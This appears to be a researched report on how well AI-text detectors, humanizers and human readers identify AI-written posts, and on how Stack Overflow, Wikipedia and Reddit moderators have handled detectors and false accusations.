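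The 98.3% detection rate at a 5% false positive rate also bears on the impossibility argument, because the difference between the two rates means that the total variation distance (TV) between the humanized and human essays was at least 0.93. The humanizers had fooled GPTZero and Binoculars without making the text statistically close to human writing. A humanizer is often a language model, and it leaves patterns of its own that a detector can learn. Masrour and colleagues also built a humanizer to evade their own retrained classifier, but that classifier still caught 93.2% of its output.

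Since then, humanizers have changed and vendors have retrained again. In January 2025, *Pangram can now detect AI humanizers* (Masrour, 2025) announced a detector that caught over 90% of high-quality humanized text. In May 2026, Pangram said that version 3.3 caught twice as many commercially humanized texts as the previous version, so the previous version must have missed at least half of the texts in that test. The company had reported over 90% recall 16 months earlier. The two tests probably used different texts, but we would expect a drop like this if humanizers had adapted in the meantime. By August, the company was reporting that Pangram 4 caught 98.83% of AI text from 13 common humanizers, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*.

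Competing vendors publish very different detection rates. GPTZero's *Detecting AI Humanized Text* reports a test with more than 12 paraphrasing tools in which GPTZero caught 93.5% of the texts, Originality.ai 57.3% and Pangram 3 only 50.2%. A vendor chooses the tools for its test and may have trained its detector on their output, so each vendor unsurprisingly comes out ahead in its own test. The independent tests of Pangram on humanized text, by Jabarian and Imas and by Karr and colleagues, disagreed even more. A detector's recall on one humanizer also may not hold for next year's version.

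A recent audit suggests that general-purpose models can help detect humanized text too, but with many false positives. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) compared human-written texts from US federal agencies with humanized AI versions of the same content. A general-purpose model called Jev separated the two with an AUROC of 0.864, while Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and RADAR reached only about 0.64 to 0.68. At a threshold of 0.5, however, Jev labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

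Wang and colleagues also checked whether humanized texts kept their facts by comparing numbers, dates, names and quotations before and after rewriting by 11 commercial tools. Every tool changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. An open humanizer, tested separately, kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in the agency texts but reworded 67–78% of the passages in quotation marks, despite instructions not to. On a question-and-answer site or a wiki, a wrong date or an altered quotation is a reason to correct or remove a post regardless of who wrote it, and a moderator can check it against the source without a detector.

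## How often is a flagged post really written by AI, and who is wrongly flagged?

Anywhere from about 7% to more than 99% of flagged posts may really be AI-written, depending on the detector's error rates and how much AI text the community gets. Detectors also wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. In 2023, detectors wrongly flagged most of a set of essays by non-native English writers, and a commercial detector tested more recently still flagged nearly a quarter of them. Many other flagged posts are ones that a person wrote and a chatbot polished, and whether those flags are mistakes depends on how you define AI-written text.

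### From error rates to precision

A moderator looking at a flagged post needs to know the detector's precision, the share of flagged posts that are AI-written. This depends on recall, on the false positive rate and on the base rate, which is the share of all posts that are AI-written:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Suppose a forum gets 10,000 posts, 250 (2.5%) written by AI and 9,750 by humans. OpenAI's 2023 classifier, with 26% recall and a 9% false positive rate, would flag 65 of the AI posts and about 878 of the human ones, so only 7% of its flags would be right. The table compares this classifier with two more accurate detectors, and its last column repeats the calculation for a forum where 30% of posts are AI-written.

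| Recall | False positive rate | AI posts flagged (of 250) | Human posts flagged (of 9,750) | Precision at 2.5% AI | Precision at 30% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 9% | 65 | 878 | 7% | 55% |
| 97% | 1% | 243 | 98 | 71% | 98% |
| 97% | 0.01% | 243 | 1 | 99.6% | almost 100% |

The bottom row roughly matches what Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Carbon on long, clean documents. Its false positive rate on this year's forum posts is unknown. If it were 1%, nearly three in ten flags would be wrong on the forum with little AI text, and about one in forty on the forum with a lot.

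Both base rates are realistic. In 2024 a detector flagged about 2.5% of Reddit comments and 37% of Medium articles. Moderators also rarely check posts at random. If they check only suspicious posts, and 30% of those are AI-written, the last column may apply even on a forum where AI text is rare. But moderators may suspect a post because its prose is stiff and polished, and the detector may flag it for the same reason. The detector's false positive rate on such posts would then be higher than usual.

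### Missed posts and false accusations

The 2023 classifier's flags were untrustworthy mainly because of its false positive rate, and its low recall mattered much less. At the lower base rate, if a detector had the same 26% recall but a false positive rate of 0.01%, 98.5% of its flags would be correct. With 97% recall and a false positive rate of 9%, only 22% would be.

Recall matters more for the posts that a detector doesn't flag. The 2023 classifier would leave about 9,060 posts unflagged on the first forum, and 2.0% of those would be AI-written, compared with 2.5% of all posts on the forum. A moderator would therefore learn almost nothing from its "human" verdict.

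When a new model comes out and recall falls, more AI posts get through, but a flag can remain good evidence if the false positive rate stays very low. A rise in false positives harms people directly, through deleted posts and suspended accounts. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, argues that a false accusation does more harm than a missed AI text, because proving one's own authorship is harder than disputing someone else's. Missed posts also do harm on a forum where readers act on bad advice, but moderators can still remove a wrong answer for being wrong, while a falsely accused member may have no way to clear their name.

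### Non-native English writers

A detector's average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for some groups. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence. It tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones.

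The TOEFL and American essays differ in more than the writers' first language, since test candidates and 13-year-olds write on different topics and in different styles. But Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary. When it made the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the average false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the words in the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. Limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, and most of these detectors were built on GPT-2 and relied heavily on predictability.

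Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran the same essays through Plagramme, a commercial detector available in 2025. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%) and none of the American ones. This is a clear improvement on the 2023 study, where even the best detector flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, but the rate is still far too high for a forum. If 2.5% of posts by such writers were AI-written and the detector caught 97% of those, only about 10% of their flagged posts would be AI-written.

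Predictability doesn't seem to explain the remaining errors, because Plagramme's scores on these essays had almost no correlation with it. Al Ali and colleagues also found no consistent bias in Czech. Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by non-native writers of Czech and 1% of those by native schoolchildren, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that learners' small vocabulary makes their text more predictable while their grammatical mistakes make it less so, and that the mistakes have the larger effect in Czech because it has many word endings to get wrong.

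This also helps explain why some kinds of language editing lower a detector's score and others raise it. The richer vocabulary that ChatGPT gave the TOEFL essays made them look more human. In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026), correcting only the grammar of non-native essays raised their AI scores by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the increase for fluent native writing.

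*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of English learners with other writers. It tested 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 American school essays, about a quarter of them by learners. Most of the detectors were more likely to classify learners' essays as AI, but the effect was usually small. Only four detectors showed an effect that was both statistically significant and a meaningful part of what explained their errors. Two of those did worse than guessing in a separate test of telling human essays from AI ones. The most accurate detector, Desklib, gave the two groups average scores that differed by only 0.001. Across all 16, the more accurate detectors tended to be less biased.

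Stowe and colleagues also found that the bias was concentrated among non-White learners. Seven detectors flagged these learners' essays significantly more often than other pupils' essays, while only one did so for White learners. Sample size may explain part of this difference, because there were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners, and a bias of the same size is harder to confirm in a smaller group.

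The August 2026 study by Park and colleagues compares 135,389 documents by non-native writers with versions of the same documents edited by native-speaking professionals. The author, topic and content are the same in both versions, so any change in the verdict comes from the editing. On documents from before ChatGPT, editing lowered the share flagged by MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%. For many of the detectors, heavier editing moved the scores further in the same direction.

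An honest improvement can therefore make a writer less likely to be flagged by one detector but more likely to be flagged by another. The study had no documents by native writers, so it can't show that non-native writers are flagged more often. It also left out commercial detectors.

Detectors therefore don't have to be biased against non-native writers, and Hao also points to research in which carefully developed detectors showed no such bias. But the bias hasn't disappeared. None of these tests covers Pangram 4.1 or the general-purpose models that did best in December 2026, so their very low average false positive rates may not hold for non-native writers.

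### Formal, autistic and other distinctive writers

Detectors can also wrongly flag fluent native writers. Smirnov tested a trained classifier on formal student essays by native English writers and on AI text generated at a high temperature, which makes it less predictable. The classifier gave the median human essay a 99.5% probability of being AI and the median AI text a 10.5% probability. A free detector, chatgpt-detector-roberta, flagged 56% of such human essays at a threshold meant to flag 1% of human text.

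Smirnov's explanation is that these classifiers mostly learn to recognise predictable prose. Predictability carries over from one generator to the next, so it helps detect text from new models, but polished human writing is predictable too. None of the remedies Smirnov tried removed the bias without making the detectors worse at recognising text from unfamiliar generators. When one detector was set to catch 90% of text from generators absent from its training data, it also flagged 69% of formal human writing from sources outside that data.

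Smirnov's conclusion that unfairness is built into this way of detecting AI text seems too strong as a claim about every detector. In the University of Chicago test, Pangram flagged none of the human news articles or novel excerpts. A vendor can retrain its detector when a new generator appears, so that the detector depends less on the one feature that carries over, and Smirnov accepts that developers can adjust a detector using their own examples of formal writing. In Smirnov's comparison, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which measure predictability against a baseline, did not rate formal human writing as more machine-like than informal writing. Smirnov's warning applies best to free classifiers that nobody updates.

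Kirichenko argues that templates, rigid instructions and editorial rules make human prose more uniform, and so more like the text that detectors flag as AI-written. A community's own rules could have this effect, for example on a wiki that requires neutral, uniform articles. Kirichenko's main experiment varied the instructions given to language models, so it doesn't show how many human authors would be wrongly flagged because of such rules. It does show that scores depend on more than authorship, because changing the instructions lowered the scores from three of the four scoring methods and raised those from the other, even though a model had written every text.

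According to *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors, a detector with good overall accuracy can still perform worse on dialect and informal English.

Autistic writers have often reported false accusations of using AI. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 communities for autistic people and 12 general ones. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts by likely-autistic writers and 1.5% of the others. Posts in the general communities were longer, and longer posts were flagged less often, so they repeated the test with every post cut to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, and the odds of a flag were 50% higher for the likely-autistic group after allowing for differences such as sentence length.

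The gap is about five extra flags per thousand posts. Chambers and Kelley used OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector, so the result is weak evidence about current tools. The groups are also approximate, since autistic people post in general communities and other people post in autistic ones. Chambers and Kelley think this mixing probably makes the measured gap too small. But the communities discuss different subjects, which could create a gap unrelated to autism. Predictability was about the same in both groups, so it didn't explain the result.

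The kind of text, or how a tester sets up the detector, can matter far more than a difference of this size. The GPT-2 detector flagged fewer than 2% of these Reddit posts but 93% of the pre-ChatGPT manuscripts that Park and colleagues tested.

### A second flag on the same author

A moderator who is unsure about one flagged post may check another by the same member. A second flag is weaker evidence than it would be if the detector's errors were independent. A writer's style usually carries over from post to post, so whatever caused the first false positive may also cause the next.

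Suppose that 2.5% of the accounts on a forum post only AI text, and that the detector has a recall of 97% and an average false positive rate of 1%. After one flag, the probability that the account is an AI account is 71%. If the moderator checks a second post and the detector flags that too, the new probability depends on how the false positives are spread among human members, as the table shows.

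| Who gets the false positives (invented) | Human members flagged twice | Probability of an AI account after two flags |
|---|---|---|
| Every member, on 1% of posts | 0.01% | 99.6% |
| 2% of members, on half of their posts | 0.5% | 83% |
| 1% of members, on all of their posts | 1% | 71% |

In the bottom row, the second flag adds no information. A moderator can't use the average false positive rate to work out which row is closest to the truth, because the rate is 1% in all three.

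Running a post through several detectors has a similar weakness, because they can all make the same mistake. In the study by Liang and colleagues, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of 91 TOEFL essays, or 20%. With an average false positive rate of 61%, seven independent detectors would all have flagged at most 0.61⁷, or about 3%, of the essays. The errors overlapped because the same essays were predictable to every detector. A member with an unusually predictable style could therefore be flagged by several detectors for writing that is entirely their own.

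### When a person wrote the post and AI polished it

These calculations assume that each post is written either by a human or by AI, but many posts are a mix of the two. For example, a member may write an answer and ask a chatbot to correct the English, and datasets and vendors can label the result differently.

Dataset builders know how each text was produced, so they can label it by its history. In OpAI-Bench, a collection of human texts that models rewrote in stages, Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a document as AI-edited even if a model rewrote only 15% of its sentences, the smallest share they tested. A vendor's detector has only the finished text, so a label such as Pangram's "AI-assisted" depends on how much AI editing is detectable there. If a model corrected two commas in a post, the post could count as AI-edited by its history even though nothing in the text shows that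 AI was used.

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, measured how detectors respond to different amounts of AI polishing. They took 300 human texts of six kinds, including speeches and paper abstracts, and had five language models revise them. Some prompts asked for a degree of polishing, from "extremely minor" to "major", and others asked for changes to a fixed share of the words, from 1% to 75%. They removed revisions that strayed too far from the original meaning and ran the remaining texts, about 14,700, through 12 detectors.

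Detectors flagged far more human texts after even slight polishing by AI. GLTR, a statistical detector, flagged 7% of the untouched texts but 41% of those with extremely minor polishing by GPT-4o. After the same light polishing by Llama 2, an older and weaker model, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. On average, the detectors flagged 45% of the texts lightly polished by Llama 2, compared with 25–32% for the other models. Two members who asked for the same help could therefore get different verdicts because they used different chatbots.

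The texts are labeled by how much polishing the prompt asked for, and a weak model may have changed more than it was told to. That could explain some of the flags on Llama 2's versions, but not why many detectors barely distinguished light polishing from heavy. The large version of the GPT-2 detector flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged about 10% whether the prompt asked for changes to 1% or 75% of the words.

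Bsharat and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT's flag rate rose and then fell as models rewrote student essays in stages. It flagged 16% of the original essays, 20% after a model had polished 15% of the sentences, and 8% once models had rewritten half. The amount of AI text may not be the only cause, because by the halfway point the model had switched from polishing sentences to shortening them. Still, this detector's score can't be used to judge how much of an essay a chatbot wrote.

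Saha and Feizi treat flags on lightly polished texts as false positives. Under the benchmarks Desai and colleagues used, the same flags would be correct. This choice can greatly change a detector's apparent precision. Suppose 250 of 10,000 posts are entirely AI-written, 1,000 are human posts that a chatbot polished, and 8,750 had no AI help. If a detector flags 97% of the first group, 30% of the second and 0.01% of the third, it flags about 543 posts. Its precision is 99.8% if polished posts count as AI and 45% if they don't.

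Saha and Feizi recommend replacing the yes-or-no verdict with labels for different degrees of AI involvement. A forum that allows AI help with grammar could then ignore some of the flags. But the middle labels are less reliable than the "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* showed this for "mixed" verdicts in its tests on older essays.

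## Can moderators and readers recognise AI text without software?

Most readers can't reliably tell AI text from human text, but some people who use language models for their own writing are very good at it. In one test, a majority vote of five such people misclassified one of 300 articles, while inexperienced readers did little better than chance. Moderators probably fall in between, though the main study of them didn't check whether their verdicts were correct. Accusations in comment threads seem to be a poor guide to who has used AI.

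A community that stops using detectors but still restricts AI text has to rely on moderators and the members who report posts to identify it. A detector's mistakes should therefore be compared with theirs. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of human posts is poor by current standards, but far better than a reader who wrongly flags half of them.

### Experienced and inexperienced readers

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge whether English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by a human or by AI. The human articles came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic. For each one, a language model wrote an article of similar length from the same title and subtitle. The readers gave a verdict on every article, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and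 a paragraph of explanation.

Four of the readers didn't use language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. On a set of 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o, these four caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. Their verdicts were little better than chance, but their average confidence was 4 out of 5. A fifth reader, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect, so Russell and colleagues recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. Without any training or feedback, these five "experts" caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones.

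The experts then judged four more sets of 60 articles, with AI articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by GPT-4o with paraphrasing, and by OpenAI's o1-Pro with and without "humanizing". To humanize the articles, Russell and colleagues gave o1-Pro a guide to the cues the experts used and told it to avoid those cues. The table compares the experts with three detectors on the same texts. The last column covers the human articles in all five sets.

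| Judge | GPT-4o caught | o1-Pro caught | Humanized o1-Pro caught | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Single expert, on average | 93% | 79% | 74% | 5.6% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 90% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 77% | 47% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 73% | 7% | 1.3% |

The majority vote was much more reliable than some of the individual experts. One expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and so caught only five of the 30 plain o1-Pro articles and none of the humanized ones. Another wrongly flagged nine of the 30 human articles in the Claude set as AI-written. The other experts usually outvoted them because they looked for different signs. One watched for stock names such as Emily and Sarah, at least one of which appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Another checked whether the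 quotations sounded like real speech.

If the experts made their mistakes independently, three or more of them would wrongly flag the same human article less than once in every 500 articles. The test is too small to confirm a rate that low. The panel made no errors on 150 human articles, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 2%, and the difference between its zero errors and Pangram's three could easily be chance.

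Word choice was the experts' most common cue, appearing in 53% of their explanations, followed by sentence structure (36%), grammar and punctuation (25%) and originality (24%). The inexperienced readers misread some of the same features. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew particular words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced readers also expected people to write more correctly than machines, when the opposite is true, and attributed anything neutral in tone to AI. But when the experts wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the writer had used a word like "delve".

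### Newer models and shorter texts

All the AI articles in that test came from 2024 models. The closest newer test involves only one reader. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), an informed reader judged 120 introductions to research papers, 60 by humans and 60 by Claude, without knowing the proportions. The reader identified 108 correctly, but mistook six AI introductions for human and six human ones for AI. That is far better than guessing, but a moderator with the same error rate would wrongly accuse one human author in ten.

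Recent tests of ordinary readers are much less encouraging. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of news texts and rated human and AI writing almost identically for all six models tested, including small ones. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) found that people correctly identified the origin of 59% of AI-written fake content but only 45% of truthful AI content. Readers may partly be treating implausible claims as a sign of AI. If so, a correct chatbot answer on a forum would be especially likely to pass as human.

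Knowing the subject doesn't necessarily help people recognise AI text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of earlier studies, covers one in which spine surgeons couldn't distinguish applicants' personal statements from AI-written ones, and another in which mental-health clinicians couldn't distinguish AI advice from experts' advice. Some of these studies had only six to eight participants, so they could easily have missed a moderate ability to tell the two apart.

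Forum posts are also harder to judge than edited articles because they are shorter. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), more than 1,000 people tried to tell bots from humans in social media threads and did poorly. Participants in the tweet study by Dawkins and colleagues expected AI tweets to be formal, grammatical and generic, with too many emojis. Those expectations fit a chatbot's default style but not the style of a fine-tuned model.

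People can improve with practice if they find out when they are wrong. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants judged whether a person or GPT-4o had written each text. Those who learned the answer after each text became more accurate and got better at judging their own reliability. Those who learned the answers only at the end made the most errors when they felt most confident. Moderators usually learn the answer late or never, because often nobody can establish who wrote a post they removed.

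### What moderators look for

Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 volunteer moderators in the summer of 2023. Together they ran more than 100 Reddit communities, and all of them came from communities that restricted AI content. (In a separate analysis, the same group found that communities devoted to creating content were the most likely to have rules about AI.)

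Twelve moderators looked for patterns in the post, such as certain phrases or a repetitive argument. Six checked the account for signs such as a post written in a very different style from the same user's replies. Four relied on knowing how people in their community normally write. Another four looked for false claims, such as a mention of a 16th-century French painter nobody had heard of. Lloyd and colleagues left out more specific signs to avoid helping people evade detection.

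Some of this evidence isn't available to a detector given only one text. But a newcomer or a non-native speaker may write differently from the regulars, and a human expert can get a fact wrong. Lloyd and colleagues cite research showing that people suspect some social groups of using AI more often than others. They were concerned that most of the moderators trusted their own methods and didn't seem aware of possible bias.

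Nine of the moderators complained about the quality of AI posts, and ten worried about relationships within the community, including losing the human contact that members came for. Eight described malicious uses, such as advertisements disguised as research and accounts that built up a reputation with automated comments before trying to influence a debate. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, said AI posts were the most threatening reason for removal, though far from the most common.

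The moderators also worried about banning someone who hadn't used AI, and sometimes watched an account for a while before acting. Watching an account takes time, and so does reading to the end of a long answer that its author may have produced in seconds. Six moderators pasted suspicious posts into detectors but didn't fully trust the results, and one said a tool had flagged every poem.

A moderator of r/news said the team removed the obvious cases, but "there has to be a lot that we're missing". The suspicion is reasonable because moderators seldom learn about the AI posts they miss, so their methods can seem to work well even if they catch only a small share of AI posts.

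Something similar happened later on r/changemyview, a debating community whose two interviewed moderators had shown little concern about AI in 2023. Outside researchers secretly ran AI accounts there, and members were outraged when they found out. Jaidka and Ahmed (*How Far Did They Go?*, 2026) analysed an archive of the AI comments and found that more than two-thirds either adopted an identity or targeted someone else's. Readers, however, often expect AI text to be impersonal. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which used AI-written discussions in the style of Reddit, participants named politeness, formality and a lack of personal stories as signs of AI.

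### Accusations in comment threads

Readers also accuse each other in public, and the accusations have become more insulting. In *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, Miklian and Katsos (2026) analysed 25 million comments from 2023 to 2026 on Reddit and Hacker News, a technology discussion site. They used a language model to judge 7,500 sampled accusations of AI use, and classified 300 confirmed ones by what the accuser was doing, such as mocking or protesting.

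The share of accusations that used a pejorative label rose more than tenfold on both sites. "AI slop" and similar phrases now make up 94% of pejorative mentions. Older words for fake posts, such as "shill" and "astroturf", showed no such rise, so the change isn't just a general increase in suspicion.

Miklian and Katsos then compared comments that had drawn an accusation with similar comments that hadn't. The features that statistically separate AI text from human text did not predict which human comments drew accusations. If accusers were recognising AI style and occasionally making mistakes, the people they wrongly accused should write more like chatbots than other people do. Miklian and Katsos conclude that the accusations serve to police who seems authentic, without screening for AI.

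The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Accusers may have used cues that nobody measured, such as the age of an account, and a result about human comments can't show how many AI comments people correctly accused. Still, a moderator shouldn't treat a string of "slop" replies as evidence against a member.

Communities also disagree about what AI writing sounds like. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, surveyed students in Vermont and collected 6,046 reasons that Wikipedia editors gave for tagging pages as AI-generated. Students associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, while editors were suspicious of enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Morgenstern and colleagues suggest that both groups were often reacting to writing that seemed wrong for its setting. In an encyclopedia, that means overly enthusiastic prose, which people can also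 write.

The Wikipedia editors' reasons became shorter over time, and more of them pointed to a community noticeboard without naming anything in the text. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags, so the data may largely reflect their habits. Some of the students read the remark "this feels very chatgpt" as dismissing someone, not as a claim about who wrote the text.

Accusations of AI use are more useful when they cite something others can check. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" to mean shallow or formulaic. But for a few books, several reviewers independently cited concrete evidence, such as leftover ChatGPT responses or an author who didn't seem to exist. A moderator can verify such evidence without being able to recognise AI prose.

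### Which errs less, people or software?

The table applies the error rates measured by Russell and colleagues to the earlier example of a forum with 10,000 posts, 250 of them written by AI. This assumes that each judge reads every post and is as accurate on posts as on the articles.

| Judge | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced reader | 142 | about 5,000 | 3% |
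| Single expert | 217 | 546 | 28% |
| Majority of five experts | 248 | 0 to about 190 | 56–100% |
| Pangram, early 2025 | 245 | 195 | 56% |

The inexperienced reader's row reflects an easier test, because those readers judged only plain GPT-4o text, whereas the experts and Pangram also judged paraphrased and humanized articles. The interviews give no error rates for moderators, but a moderator who often uses language models might do about as well as a single expert, and one who doesn't might do little better than chance. Both would probably do worse on short posts than on articles.

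The best software has also improved since that test. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged almost no human documents in the December 2026 test by Desai and colleagues. That test used different texts, so the comparison is loose, but a single moderator is very unlikely to match the software's false positive rate. Moderators who replaced a detector this good with their own impressions would probably accuse more innocent people. Replacing a free detector that flags 8% of human text might make little difference, or even help, if the moderators were as good as the experts.

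A panel of five experts may rival good software, but Russell and colleagues paid $2 per verdict, so getting five verdicts on each of the 10,000 posts would cost $100,000. They accept that human review can't keep up with forum moderation. A panel is more practical for the few disputed posts that could get someone banned, provided its members judge each post separately before discussing it.

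## What have Stack Exchange, Wikipedia and Reddit done about detectors?

Stack Exchange told its moderators to stop using detectors in 2023, after a test in which two detectors wrongly flagged about a third of human posts. Moderators went on strike, largely because the same instruction also stopped them from acting on other evidence of AI use. Two months later, they won back most of that power. Wikipedia's speedy-deletion rule for AI pages relies on faults that any editor can check, such as invented references. Reddit allows AI-written posts unless a community bans them, and Reddit itself checks for automated accounts, not AI prose. By contrast, two smaller forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, automatically reject or label posts based on a detector's score.

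### Stack Overflow's ban

Stack Exchange is a network of 173 question-and-answer sites, the largest of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers. A company owns the network, but volunteers elected by each site's users do most of the moderating. On December 5, 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out, the Stack Overflow moderators who had worked that weekend consulted the company and then announced a temporary ban on AI-written posts.

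Stack Overflow's ban is still in force. *Policy* (2026), the current version of the announcement, covers all use of AI in posts, including asking a chatbot to reword an answer the user wrote. It explains that AI answers are often wrong but look right, and that users had posted thousands of them. An expert often had to read an answer carefully to find the mistake, so the volunteers couldn't keep up.

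The moderators therefore chose to deal with users instead of individual posts. Under the policy, they can sanction someone they believe has used AI even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable. The company later let them suspend people for 30 days on a first offence, which made a wrong verdict much more harmful to an honest author. It also increased the wait between new users' first posts from three minutes to 30, which slows a flood of answers without anyone having to judge who wrote them.

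### The company's detector test

On May 29, 2023, Stack Exchange sent its moderators a private memo, which it published two months later (Stack Exchange, 2023). The memo told them to stop using detectors to support claims of AI use, and to stop suspending people for AI content in general. The company had run detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, and the detectors wrongly flagged 32% of the posts, give or take 6 percentage points. The margins of error suggest a sample of only about 100 posts, but even the low end, 26%, is far too high for moderation.

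Using two detectors together didn't solve the problem. According to the memo, accepting a flag from either detector would raise the error rate to around 50%, while requiring both to agree would lower it to 12% (give or take 7 points). These figures fit together. If 32% is the average for the two detectors, the share of human posts that at least one of them flags is

32% + 32% − 12% = 52%

The first two terms each include the posts that both detectors flagged, so the subtraction removes the double count. Flagging a post when either detector did therefore raised the error by about two-thirds, and the company already considered the 12% too high.

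The memo then wrongly states that half of the posts flagged under the either-detector rule could be human. Its 50% figure is the share of human posts that the rule flags. Suppose 2.5% of answers are AI-written, the company's estimate for early 2023, and the two detectors together catch them all. If moderators scanned every answer, about 95% of the flags would be wrong. If they scanned only suspicious posts and half of those were AI-written, about 34% of the flags would be wrong.

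The company also looked for bias, having read research showing that detectors often flag non-native English writers. It didn't know its users' native languages, so it compared suspensions by country. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as expected from their share of participation, users in Bangladesh 2.7 times, users in India 1.75 times and users in the United States 0.6 times.

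Commenters pointed out that people in some countries might simply use ChatGPT more. Stack Overflow's developer survey that year gives this some support, since 83.6% of respondents from India used AI tools or planned to, the highest share of any country. A sixfold gap between Pakistan and the United States is still large enough to worry about, but the suspension figures alone can't separate bias from real differences in AI use.

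Under the memo, the only acceptable evidence of AI use was an admission by the author, and moderators weren't allowed to ask for one. Text obviously copied from a chatbot, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission. If the timing of someone's posts looked suspicious, moderators could only review the quality of the posts. They could still suspend people for repeatedly posting poor answers, as long as they didn't give AI use as the reason.

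### Did moderators suspend the wrong people?

In June the company published more data in a post called *GPT on the platform*. Stack Exchange had tested one of the two detectors, hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, on 500 answers from before ChatGPT. Each answer had at least 400 characters. The results show how far a moderator would have had to raise the threshold:

| Threshold | Human answers wrongly flagged |
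|---|---|
| 0.50 | 18% |
| 0.90 | about 8% |
| 0.97 | 5% |
| 0.9975 | 2% |

The company wanted a false positive rate below 2% before it would even discuss using a detector. The last row is very uncertain, because 2% of 500 is only ten answers. The company also didn't report how many AI answers the detector would still catch at such a high threshold. (Pangram 4 would meet the 2% standard easily on web pages from before 2022.)

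Moderators also looked at evidence other than the detector's results. To find out whether the suspensions were wrong, the company compared their number with an estimate of how much AI text users were posting. Its site saves a draft a few seconds after a user stops typing, so a pasted answer usually leaves fewer drafts than a typed one. Many people save few drafts anyway, so the number of drafts can't identify individual AI answers, but a change in the overall pattern gives a rough count. The company estimated that users had posted about 700 AI answers a week in early 2023, and only 70–100 a week by June.

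Suspensions hadn't fallen in the same way. Before the ban, when people posted three or more answers in a week, moderators suspended about 0.4% of them within the next three weeks. After the ban, the share rose to 6.6% and stayed near that level. If each suspended person had posted three AI answers, the site would have had 330 a week. Since the estimate was at most 100, the company concluded that many of the suspensions were probably mistakes.

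The company called 330 a minimum, but that figure assumes that 110 people each posted three AI answers. If each had posted one AI answer and written the other two, the total would be 110, close to the company's own estimate. The draft count could also be too low. The company had checked it against other measures only when AI answers were at their peak, and people who later learned to edit pasted answers would have left more drafts.

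The company also suspected that suspensions were driving people away. The number of frequent answerers had fallen by 42% since ChatGPT's release, or 2.4% a week on average. About a third of each week's frequent answerers had also been frequent answerers in the previous eight weeks. Multiplying that share by the suspension rate gave an expected loss of about 2.2% a week, close to the actual 2.4%. The match isn't strong evidence, because the number had been falling since 2016 and ChatGPT's arrival may have discouraged people in other ways. The company admitted that it had no direct evidence that suspensions caused the decline, but argued that losing 7% of active contributors this way would be a serious problem even if every suspension were correct.

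The most direct evidence came from appeals. The company could normally confirm a moderator's reasons for a suspension, but often couldn't when the suspension was for suspected AI use. This shows poor records or weak evidence, but not that the suspended users were innocent. The company acknowledged that it couldn't list any wrongful suspensions, because it had no reliable way to tell human posts from AI ones.

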